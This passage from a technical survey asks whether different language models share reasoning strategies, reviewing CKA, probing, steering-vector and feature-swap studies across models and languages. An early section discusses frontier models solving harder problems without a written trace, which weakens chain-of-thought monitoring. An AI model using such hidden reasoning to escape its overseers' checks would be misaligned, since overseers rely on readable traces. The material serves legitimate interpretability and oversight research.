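A more direct test of shared strategy would use problems that none of the models can solve without writing out the steps. Researchers could change one intermediate result in a trace and check whether every model changes its later steps in the same way. If so, this would show only that the models continue a given method in the same way. To find out whether they choose the same method, researchers would have to compare the traces the models write on their own.

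### How far the limit still binds

The argument for a shared strategy applies only to problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps, and there are fewer of these than there used to be. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without written working, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

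Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the institute's study, had not expected monitorability to weaken so quickly in some respects.

OpenAI's November 2026 study found a similar trend in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked reasoning without a trace to better text prediction. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the causes also include changes in architecture, training methods and pressure to save computing power. A smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, but the long trace takes more computation to produce.

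One of the architectural changes, *recurrent depth*, affects the premise that information can return to an early layer only through text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that GPT-6 Astra has this feature. Information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, and the model uses some layers more than once before it produces a token. A network with 100 layers that runs through them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200.

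Looping raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A network with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth, which a long enough chain will exceed. In the earlier formula, doubling $L$ roughly halves the number of intermediate results the network has to write. The argument would fail only if a model could loop for as long as a problem required, because it could then work through a chain of any length without writing text.

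Astra seems to be far from that point. Jakub Pachocki said in September 2026 that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. So extra depth alone probably doesn't explain the jump from six minutes to 40, although a student's time is only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps. Astra may also have learned methods that do more in parallel, as combining the updates does in the worked example.

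Astra still has to write a trace on harder problems, but Understanding AI expects it to be shorter than those of earlier models and perhaps harder to interpret. A shorter trace contains fewer intermediate results to compare with another model's and leaves more of the strategy in the unwritten computation between those results.

The limit also differs between models. Without writing a trace, Astra may be able to solve a problem that takes a student 20 minutes and is far beyond an older model. If both models write out the same solution, the older one needs the text to get its answer, while Astra may not. Researchers should therefore check how well each model does on the same problems when it can't write anything down before they treat matching traces as evidence of a shared strategy.

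## Do different models' hidden states share a geometry when they reason?

Two models can write the same steps and still compute each one differently. Comparing their hidden states might reveal this, but researchers can't compare them number by number. One model's hidden state may contain 2,048 numbers and another's 5,120, and even models of the same size use different axes. Researchers therefore compare geometries, checking whether inputs that are close together in one model's hidden states are also close together in the other's.

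### How to score a match

The most common score is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Both models get the same $n$ inputs, and the researchers record one hidden state per input. The first model's hidden states form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the second's form the rows of $Y$, after subtracting each column's average. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ then contains the similarity of every pair of inputs in the first model, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. CKA measures how well these two tables of similarities agree, and it simplifies to

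$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to a constant factor, and 0 if no number in one model's hidden states correlates with any number in the other's.

Rotating or reflecting a model's hidden states, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them in only one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear change can't distinguish two models when each hidden state contains at least as many numbers as there are inputs, which is common.

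The three small adding networks from earlier show the effect of this choice. Network A stores both input numbers, B stores them with the first multiplied by four, and C stores only half the sum. The table gives their hidden states for the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), with the averages subtracted.

| Network | Centred hidden states | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.33, −0.67), (0.67, −0.67), (−0.33, 1.33) | 1 |
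| B | (−1.33, −0.67), (2.67, −0.67), (−1.33, 1.33) | 0.64 |
| C | (−0.5, 0), (0, 0), (0.5, 0) | 0.69 |

For A and C, the only nonzero entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is 1, so the numerator is 1. The two norms in the denominator are about 2.91 and 0.5, so the result is 1 / (2.91 × 0.5), or about 0.69.

C scores higher than B, even though B does the same thing as A in stretched coordinates and C discards information. The order depends on the inputs, and it reverses if the two input numbers vary independently and by the same amount, with B scoring 0.75 and C scoring 0.71.

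A different kind of score, *neighbour overlap*, depends only on which inputs are close to each other. For each input, researchers find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share the two lists have in common. With $k=1$, two of the three inputs have the same nearest neighbour in networks A and B, so the overlap is 0.67.

### The claim that models converge

Much of the recent interest in these scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so good enough models of either should arrange things in the same way.

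Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that neighbours were more similar among models that did well on many tasks than among models that did badly. They then gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text had caption neighbours that more closely matched the vision models' picture neighbours. Language models with closer matches also tended to do better at grade-school maths.

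Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of the similarity between models' representations. A model that must handle more tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. All three would apply to language models that learn to reason. But the overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, though this is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

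*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. One problem is that wider hidden states score higher by chance. If both models' hidden states were pure noise, with $d$ numbers each, their CKA on $n$ inputs would still be roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 4,096 numbers and 200 inputs, that is 0.95. Real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the chance score, but it can remain well above zero.

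Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its hidden state for a picture of a boat might go with the other model's hidden state for a caption about a cathedral. They repeat this many times and find a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

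$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{\text{obs}}$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible one. If the original CKA is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6, the corrected score is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them.

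This is not settled either. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level for the highest score over all layers differs between models. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between the highest score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, correcting CKA did not change the direction of its trend. They also attribute some of the disagreement about neighbour overlap to the number of inputs. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are much closer, so the test measures similarity at a finer scale.

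The dispute concerns only how models represent pictures and captions, and models could use the same representation in different ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the similar criticism that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to analyse what representations do in a task.

### Similarity on problems that models solve and fail

Usama and Chang tested whether a shared geometry comes with shared reasoning. They gave 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 200 problems each in grade-school maths, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to check whether size mattered. The main scores are averages over the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

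| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Trained models on all 800 problems | 0.612 |
| The same models before any training | 0.864 |

The first two rows show that models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. If models succeeded because they shared a strategy, they should instead be most alike on the problems they solve. Neighbour overlap followed the same pattern (0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones), and the gap was about as large with the two biggest models included. Pairs of models were also more alike on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906).

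Usama and Chang think this happens because attention spreads out on hard problems. In their explanation, a model that cannot identify the relevant parts of a question draws a little from every part, so different models end up with a similar blend. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models had solved. This is only a correlation, though, and they did not change the attention to test whether similarity changed with it.

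The gap between the hard and easy groups might also come from their mix of subjects. Every model probably separates maths questions from questions about everyday life, so a group that mixes subjects more evenly would get a higher score for that reason alone. The hard and easy groups contained only 201 and 224 problems, far fewer than the number of dimensions in a typical hidden state, so chance similarity may be high in both. That wouldn't explain the gap, though, because the groups are almost the same size.

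Results within each subject avoid this problem but are less uniform. Hard problems scored higher than easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 in common misconceptions, but by a negligible 0.007 in everyday situations. In maths, hard problems scored lower, with a CKA of 0.76 compared with 0.89 for easy ones.

### Why maths might be different

Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that get the answer right must work in similar ways. A science question might have several good lines of reasoning, so successful models could differ. This fits the results on modular addition in small networks.

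However, Usama and Chang came up with this explanation after seeing the result. Each subject also has only 200 problems, split into hard, medium and easy, and CKA tends to be higher by chance in small groups. A good test would be to repeat the comparison on other subjects with few correct methods. Usama and Chang predict that formal logic and symbol manipulation will behave like maths.

The exception matters because much of the research on written reasoning uses maths problems. In maths, where models most often write out a calculation, the result looks more like what the single-strategy hypothesis predicts.

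### Before and after the decision

To find where the models start to differ, Usama and Chang trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They defined the start of the "post-decision" stage as the first layer where the probe beat chance. In 89 of the 91 model pairs, CKA similarity fell by more than 0.40 from the earlier layers to the later ones. They conclude that models process a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

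The drop is large, but the boundary marks where a probe can first predict success, which may not be where the model settles on an answer. The low score after the boundary is also hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 that the same study found in deep layers. The two results may differ because of how the researchers matched the layers, since the boundary falls at a different depth in each model. Also, a model's last layers prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies may have to arrange that information differently even if they found the answer the same way.

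The researchers recorded the hidden states at the last token of the input, before the models had written anything, and this is the study's most important limitation for legible reasoning. "Before" and "after" the decision refer to groups of layers in a single forward pass, rather than the start and end of a trace. If a model needs 200 tokens of working to solve a problem, this pass produces only the first of them. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap from 0.60 to 0.52, but the researchers still recorded the hidden states before the models wrote any steps.

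The study is therefore indirect evidence about reasoning traces, because it concerns how similarly models represent a question just before they begin to write. While writing, the models could converge on the same intermediate results or move further apart.

### Information that models share but don't use

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict one model's success from its hidden states, then used it to predict another model's success. It was right 66% of the time on average, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). It beat that baseline in 78 of the 91 model pairs, which makes a fluke less likely. A poor conversion between the models' hidden states could also make the match look weaker than it is.

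Usama and Chang then removed the directions in the hidden states that the probe relied on. This changed 1.5% of the models' answers in the first test, which used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger test, which used problems that at least ten models had solved, it changed an average of 5.5% of answers across eight models. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but make little use of it.

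That seems right, but it is weak evidence about strategies. A model can answer a question without any sign that it will probably succeed. The probe might, for example, have learned to recognise maths questions, which models often get wrong. Removing that information shouldn't change many answers, whether or not the models reason in the same way. A more relevant test would remove an intermediate result, such as the product of two numbers in a longer calculation.

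Untrained models, which have random weights and can't solve anything, provide a more informative comparison. Their CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, and neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. The networks probably start out similar because they have the same basic design and receive the same text, and even random weights preserve some of the differences between inputs. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that two models share a strategy, or even that they have learned anything in common.

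### Where a model is in its solution

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden states in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B as they solved grade-school problems in numbered steps. The versions were the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each step label and trained linear probes to recognise each step number from it.

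The probes worked well, especially in deeper layers. They distinguished step 1 from all the others with more than 99% accuracy at every layer, but recognising step 5 took several more layers. The hidden states seem to encode how far the solution has progressed.

Sun and colleagues then compared the models directly by applying probes trained on one version to another version's hidden states. Without retraining, the probes were more than 90% accurate at the best layer for nearly every combination. This is good evidence that the three models share a geometry during written reasoning, but two of them started from the base model's weights and may have inherited its axes. When McCann compared separately trained models, components from one run worked on another only after a rotation. The transfer in Llama shows that further training left this structure mostly in place, but models from different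 families might not share it.

When the instruction-following model in the same study could answer in any format, many of its answers had no step labels. The CKA between hidden states from these free-format answers and those from numbered answers was low, at about 0.48. Yet the old probes recognised equivalent points in the new answers with 83% to 93% accuracy, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Particular information can therefore stay in the same place even when the overall geometry differs greatly.

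Information about mistakes was less stable across tasks. Hidden states followed similar paths at first for correct and incorrect solutions, then separated near the end. A classifier could use this difference to predict errors before the final answer, scoring up to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 on harder maths and 0.64 on general knowledge. Models may record their progress in much the same way across tasks, even if the way they go wrong varies with the task.

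When a solution drifted from the average path of correct solutions, Sun and colleagues nudged its hidden states back towards that path. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps, but barely changed on problems with five or fewer. This is some causal evidence, and it suggests that the path matters in longer solutions, at least in the one model they tested.

### What kind of step a model is writing

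A step's number doesn't show what the step does. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted passages from maths traces into eight types, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. They trained probes to recognise each type in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B.

In all three models, hidden states separated the types of reasoning step well, most clearly in the middle layers. The average score for Qwen3-8B was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier that used only the words in the passage and 0.718 for one that used only the passage's position in the trace. The same word could also have different hidden states in different types of step. Blocking attention to the preceding 30 tokens weakened the signal at the start of a step, so the signal depended partly on the earlier reasoning.

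The study found a similar kind of structure in each model. This resembles a shared vocabulary of reasoning steps, but it does not show that the structure is the same in all of them. The researchers trained separate probes for each model and did not test whether a probe from Qwen would work in Gemma, so each model may separate recall from arithmetic along its own directions.

It is also unclear how much the types reveal about computation. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, and it matched the majority of human readers on 76% of a sample. A model that only tracked what kind of sentence it was writing could have similar hidden states. The signal was nearly as strong when Qwen3-8B made a factual error in the step (0.955) as when it did not (0.971). The probes can detect that the model is writing a deduction even when the deduction is wrong, but they do not show how the model reached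 its conclusion.

### The shape of a longer path

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) followed hidden states over whole solutions in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families, on 500 problems each in competitive programming, maths and logic. Their main measure was *directness*, the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden state divided by the length of the path between them:

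$$D=\frac{\lVert h_T-h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Someone who walks three kilometres east and then four kilometres north has walked seven kilometres and ends up five kilometres from the start, for a directness of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Longer paths tend to be less direct because they have more opportunities to turn. Harder problems also lead to longer traces, so paths look less direct on harder problems before any correction for length. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated how much directness each model should lose through length alone and subtracted that effect. The table shows the median remaining correlation between difficulty and directness for each group of models.

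| Problems | Reasoning models | Instruction-following models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the hidden states of reasoning models took more direct paths on harder problems than the length of their traces would predict, and those of ordinary models did not. The reasoning models were also much better at programming, which might account for the difference, but the difference remained when the researchers looked at correct and incorrect solutions separately. It was small in maths and almost disappeared in logic.

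Reasoning training can therefore come with a change in how hidden states move, as well as longer traces. But the researchers reduced each path to a summary number before comparing models, and two models' paths can be equally direct even if the models compute different intermediate results.

The written traces also varied. In programming, four reasoning models that had learned from R1 showed the pattern more strongly when they changed approach or expressed uncertainty, while in Phi-4-Reasoning the pattern was most closely associated with checking its work. Gjølbye and colleagues take this as evidence against a single universal mechanism. The evidence is suggestive, but they measured the behaviour and the geometry in the same traces, so the text could have caused the movement in the hidden states rather than the reverse.

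*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports another difference between subjects. The number of dimensions needed to describe traces about law fell from 501 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 274 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The number barely changed for science and stayed at 501 for maths. The repeated 501 may mean that the measurement had reached its upper limit, in which case a change in maths could have gone undetected.

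### What similarity can and can't establish

High similarity between two models' hidden states is evidence that the models make some of the same distinctions between inputs. This makes it more likely that a probe trained on one model will work on the other after a simple conversion, such as a rotation. But models can use the same distinctions differently, as a network that sorts a list and one that counts duplicates might.

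Low similarity is just as ambiguous. Braun and colleagues proved that a network's hidden states can be rearranged without changing what the network computes, and Sun and colleagues' probes kept working when CKA was below 0.5. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used CKA to compare networks trained on the same task and found that they grouped by architecture. The groups may have learned different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different coordinates.

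Sun and Toneva's congruity test is a better way to interpret such scores because it also compares each model with a variant of itself. A comparable test for written reasoning could use the chain of updates from the previous section. Several models from unrelated families would solve it twice, once by updating a running value and once by combining the updates first. Researchers would record the hidden states after each written result, compare them, and correct the similarity scores for chance. If the models share a geometry for each method, different models using the same method should resemble each other more than a single model resembles itself across the two methods. Researchers would then have to change an intermediate result inside each model to find out whether the shared geometry affects the answer.

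## Can the internal features behind readable reasoning be exchanged between models and languages?

If two models share a mechanism, a part from one should do the same job in the other after researchers convert it to the other's coordinates. Suppose both models are working through a chain of updates, and the next step is to multiply by 6 and add 1. Researchers could take the hidden state that holds 47 in the first model, convert it, and insert it into the second model while that model is working on a different number. If the second model then computes 283, the two must store and use such numbers in much the same way. Similar geometry or a probe that works in both models cannot show that the second model uses the stored numbers.

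An exchange can still mislead, because the transferred part may only trigger a mechanism of the receiving model's own, and because a part that does nothing will pass perfectly if success means that the output stays the same.

A successful exchange is also stronger evidence that a mechanism is general when the two systems are less closely related. A multilingual model processes a French sentence and its English translation with the same weights, and a reasoning model starts out with its base model's weights. Models from different companies have much less in common.

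### From a base model to its reasoning-trained version

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model's advantage inside the base model it came from. To find out what kinds of reasoning step each reasoning model takes, they first trained sparse autoencoders, the kind of small network that McCann used to compare training runs. For a hidden state $x$, the network calculates features $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

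$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}},K)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first part calculates a value for every feature and keeps only the $K$ largest. The second multiplies each active feature's direction by its value and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, which training brings as close to $x$ as possible. Because few features can be active at once, each tends to represent a recurring pattern. Researchers try to name that pattern by reading the passages that activate the feature most.

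Venhoff and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each sentence and used only 5 to 15 features per model, so that each feature would cover a broad type of step, such as checking a result. They then built a hybrid of the two models:

1. For each type of step, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.
2. The base model writes the solution, while the reasoning model predicts each next token alongside it.
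3. Where the two disagree, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the type of step, and the researchers add the matching vector to the base model's hidden state.

The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths for three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
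| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Over three sets of maths problems, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but that average seems to include QwQ. The four models trained only by imitation average about 8%.

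They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model *when* to use steps the base model can already carry out, while imitation teaches it new ones. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the first claim. Choosing the type of step at random cut the share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

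The contrast between training methods is less certain. All four reinforcement-learning models come from one project and all four imitators learned from R1, so other differences between the projects might contribute to it. Much of the improvement in Sullivan and Koller's Qwen model came from learning to stop after answering. If some of the gap here has the same source, a few vectors could close that part without showing much about reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good vectors for the imitators.

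Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one kind of step, backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another. They ran the same traces through Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-trained descendant. In each model, they averaged the hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step and subtracted the overall average.

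Adding the base model's direction to the descendant made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as effectively as adding the descendant's own direction. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. But neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two models therefore share a feature, but only the descendant has a mechanism that turns it into backtracking.

The direction does not work by directly raising the probability of "wait". It is only part of the mechanism, because it was often active when the model did not backtrack and sometimes inactive when it did. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid for the same pair of models closed none of the gap on average, which fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model lacks something the model trained from it learned.

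### Sending a direction to another model

Features in a base model and its descendant start out identical, so these results can't show whether a separately trained model would develop the same ones. Models of different sizes are a harder test because their hidden states have different lengths, so researchers need a more general conversion than the rotation that aligned McCann's training runs.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, propose that a capability corresponds to a direction that a linear map can carry from one model to another. They gave the source model the same questions with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step work and one asking only for the answer, and took the average difference in hidden states as the direction. To convert it, they recorded both models' hidden states on a shared set of questions, reduced each set to its main directions,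 and found the matrix

$$W^{\star}=\arg\min_{W}\lVert \hat{X}_{S}W-\hat{X}_{T}\rVert_F^2$$

where $\hat{X}_S$ and $\hat{X}_T$ are the reduced hidden states of the source and target models. They then added the converted direction at every layer of the target while it answered with the answer-only prompt. The table gives its accuracy on grade-school maths.

| Target model | Source of the direction | Answer-only prompt | With the direction added | Step-by-step prompt instead |
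|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |

In the Gemma rows, the 2-billion-parameter model solves few problems even when asked to work step by step, yet its direction raised the larger model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%, so the skill can't have come from the smaller model. The direction seems to do roughly what the words "think step by step" do, and the larger model then solves the problem using its own abilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues also compare the direction to prompting.

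They also transferred directions that separate a base model from its fully trained version. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a maths test from 61.1% to 71.3%, but the reverse transfer lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 52.3% to 49.5%. After steering, models began their answers with a much narrower range of words, which again suggests that the direction mainly affects how a solution starts. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report gains from transfers between model families, but call those experiments preliminary.

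Directions for particular kinds of reasoning step transferred between models in one study but not in another. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from one model for reasoning behaviours improved two others with the same architecture. Gjølbye and colleagues took directions from an R1-trained Qwen model for behaviours such as changing strategy, and tried four of them at nine strengths in an ordinary instruction-following Qwen model. Accuracy, length and the behaviours themselves did not change consistently.

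One explanation, suggested by Ward and colleagues' result, is that the ordinary model has nothing that responds to these directions. The directions may also have been noisy. *Reliable Control-Point Selection* reran a model from 541 points where keywords had marked a reasoning behaviour, and 93.3% of those behaviours failed to recur reliably.

### Between model families

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map between each pair of models. They give every model the same 300 reference prompts, or *anchors*, and describe any direction by its cosine similarity to the model's hidden state for each anchor. A direction then becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the length of the model's hidden states. They average these lists over several source models to get $c$, and convert it for a new model with

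$$v=\hat{A}^{\top}c$$

where the rows of $\hat{A}$ are the new model's normalised hidden states for the anchors. The new model contributes no examples of the behaviour.

Directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi agreed well, with an average cosine of 0.79, but Gemma's had a cosine of only 0.19 with the others. Kim and Han chose the layer in each model where the families agreed best, so the 0.79 probably slightly overstates the agreement. The converted directions also worked as steering vectors between unrelated models, raising refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points.

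However, refusal is a simple behaviour. Two of the ten directions concern maths and scientific reasoning, but they separate questions on those subjects from other questions, so a detector built on them can recognise a maths problem without showing how the model solves it.

Other work on conversion has found similar results for behaviours and concepts that aren't reasoning steps. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that most vectors moved between different sizes of Llama 3 or GPT-2 had effects like those of the receiving model's own vectors. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), converted concept vectors were more effective than random ones in most layers with the better conversion methods, but they were less effective than the receiving model's own vectors.

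Steering may raise accuracy on a reasoning task without improving the reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors on logic questions where the correct label was always "entailment", meaning that one statement follows from another. A small Llama model got 99.6% right, but a vector meant to improve its logic on other questions cut this to 40.4%, because the model then answered "contradiction" 298 times out of 500. A vector for a Qwen model pushed it towards "entailment" and raised its score. Either vector would appear to improve reasoning on questions where the label it promotes is correct.

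### One problem in many languages

A multilingual model can write out the same solution in English, Russian or Thai. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the hidden computation is also the same across languages. They cut off the reasoning traces of three R1-trained Qwen models at many points, in 11 languages, and asked for the answer immediately.

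On grade-school problems, the models often gave the right answer before it appeared in the trace. Liu and colleagues score this from 0 to 1, giving credit for early correct answers not yet stated in the trace. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems it scored only 0.06 even in English. Some of the early answers were probably memorised. When the researchers changed a number in problems the models had solved without a trace, the models still gave the old answer to about 30% of them in at least one of ten attempts.

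Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct answer. The curves had much the same shape in every language. Hidden states were also closer to the English ones for widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, than for Telugu or Swahili. They infer that the models follow an English-centred pathway.

It is plausible that these features can be exchanged between languages, but the evidence shows only that hidden states are similar. Some similarity is expected because the answer is the same number in every language, so the last layers have to prepare the same digits however the model arrived at them. For German and similar languages, hidden states were nearly as close to the English ones in wrong solutions as in right ones. That may mean the pathway is stable, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or that the similarity reflects the question more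 than the reasoning.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, swapped features between languages. They used five models and kept only grade-school problems that a model had solved in all six languages. Their autoencoders had at least 8,192 features, of which at most 128 could be active at once. For a problem solved in both German and French, they found the features active in both traces and replaced the German values with the French ones. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of its reasoning, where a small change means that the features are interchangeable.

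They compared ordinary autoencoders with ones also trained to give similar features to different traces of the same problem. This extra goal raised the CKA between languages almost everywhere. If similar geometry reliably predicted that features could be exchanged, swaps should have become less disruptive too.

| Model | Active features shared between languages (ordinary autoencoder) | Typical gain in CKA | Layers where each swapped feature became less disruptive |
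|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in similarity but mixed results on swaps, and in Gemma every layer got worse. Both kinds of autoencoder were applied to the same model, so the extra similarity came from a change in how researchers described the hidden states. A high CKA is therefore not a reliable sign that parts are interchangeable.

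Some content seems to carry over between languages. In 25 of 28 comparisons, swapping in values from the same problem in another language did less damage than swapping in values from a different problem or shuffled values. But the most widely shared features respond to cues such as the punctuation before an answer or the verb that introduces it, so they may reflect how a solution is laid out more than how the model calculates. The large differences between models make it risky to generalise Liu and colleagues' English-centred pathway beyond Qwen.

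### Prose, mathematics and code

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, expressed 18 reasoning concepts in English, Chinese, French, mathematical notation, Python and a structured list. In five base models, they averaged the hidden states for each concept over all six forms and found the ten directions that best separate the concepts. They then replaced only that part of a hidden state with its counterpart from another form:

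$$h'=h_{\text{target}}+B^{\top}B\,(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})$$

The rows of $B$ are the ten directions. After the swap, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 44% to 56% when the whole hidden state was replaced.

Yuan and Su conclude that the ten directions carry reasoning content in a form that all six notations share. But swapping ten random directions preserved about 99%, so a change that does almost nothing gets the best score on this measure. Removing the ten concept directions altered the output, but much less than removing the directions that distinguish the notations. A more convincing test would insert a different concept and check whether the model's continuation changes to match.

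Their other main finding is a gap between prose and code. Replacing the whole hidden state for a piece of mathematics with the one for its English version preserved 65% to 73% of the likely next tokens, compared with 16% to 22% for its Python version. They attribute the gap to the difference between stating a fact and giving a procedure.

The examples don't match closely, though. The English version of one inference has two premises, that the ground is wet if it rains and that it rains, and the conclusion that the ground is wet. The Python version defines a function that returns `q` if `p` is true. It contains no reference to rain and no conclusion, so some of the gap may come from this difference in content.

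The ten-direction subspaces also had a similar structure in different models, with average correlations between 0.79 and 0.92 after the best linear matching. Yuan and Su did not transfer anything between models, so this result again shows only a similarity. The models also only read these passages, so the result does not show that the similarity holds when they write a trace.

### Learning what "attack" means

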